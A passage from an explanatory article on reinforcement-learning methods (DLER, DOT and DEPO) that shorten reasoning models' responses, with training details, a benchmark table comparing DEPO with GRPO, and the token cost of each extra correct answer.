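A low length limit can also remove the training signal. In DLER's experiments, nearly half of the questions initially gave no signal because all 16 responses scored zero, mostly for being too long. Later, about 40 percent gave none because all 16 were correct. Liu, Dong and colleagues replaced both kinds of question with others that had mixed results. They also calculated the standard deviation over the whole batch and loosened GRPO's clipping rule.

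They report that this shortened the 7B model's responses by more than 70 percent without losing accuracy. When Wu, Chen and colleagues retested the model, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 55.1 to 50.6 percent, though the 1.5B version improved from 30.0 to 35.8 percent.

DOT, the method from Wu, Chen and colleagues, acts only when every response to a question is correct, so it doesn't cut off responses to hard questions. It cuts off any response more than three standard deviations longer than the average. The shortened response usually loses its answer and scores zero, so training discourages the extra length. This affects only about 0.5 percent of responses. Much of the reduction in length may come from DOT's training limit, since the 8,192-token limit alone shortened AIME responses by a similar amount in the study by Liu, Zhou and colleagues.

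### What DEPO saves and costs

*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes DEPO, a method that aims to reduce the text a model writes after reaching the right answer. A second model finds the sentence where a correct response first reaches that answer. Training then gives the text after that sentence less credit, depending on how many times the model rechecks the result or starts again. With four rechecks or restarts, that text gets 57 percent of the usual credit.

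DEPO also penalizes correct responses for length, more strongly on easier questions. So that this penalty doesn't discourage correct answers, DEPO keeps their advantages positive and never gives a wrong answer a positive advantage.

The table compares DEPO with ordinary GRPO on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Benchmark | Original | GRPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 49.6%, 10,670 tokens | 55.0%, 9,913 | 52.7%, 6,580 |
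| AIME 2025 | 39.8%, 11,068 tokens | 42.0%, 10,709 | 39.2%, 7,092 |
| AMC 2023 | 87.8%, 5,794 tokens | 88.1%, 5,613 | 90.5%, 3,215 |
| MATH-500 | 92.8%, 3,601 tokens | 93.4%, 3,527 | 94.4%, 2,318 |

DEPO cut average response length by about 38 percent compared with the original model. Overlong responses made up 10.7 percent of samples with GRPO and 0.1 percent with DEPO. Tan and colleagues trace many of these to repetition.

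On the two easier benchmarks, DEPO's responses were shorter and more accurate than GRPO's, but on the AIME contests it scored 2.3 and 2.8 points lower. With the 1.5B model, it scored 2.7 and 2.5 points lower on those contests. Tan and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best balance of length and accuracy, which may inflate DEPO's results.

Whether the accuracy loss on AIME matters depends on the value of a correct answer. On AIME 2024, GRPO scores 2.3 points higher than DEPO but uses 3,333 more tokens per question, or about 145,000 more tokens for each additional correct answer. At $10 per million tokens, each additional correct answer costs about $1.45. That would be a lot to pay for help with a homework question, but little for solving a problem that would take a mathematician an afternoon.
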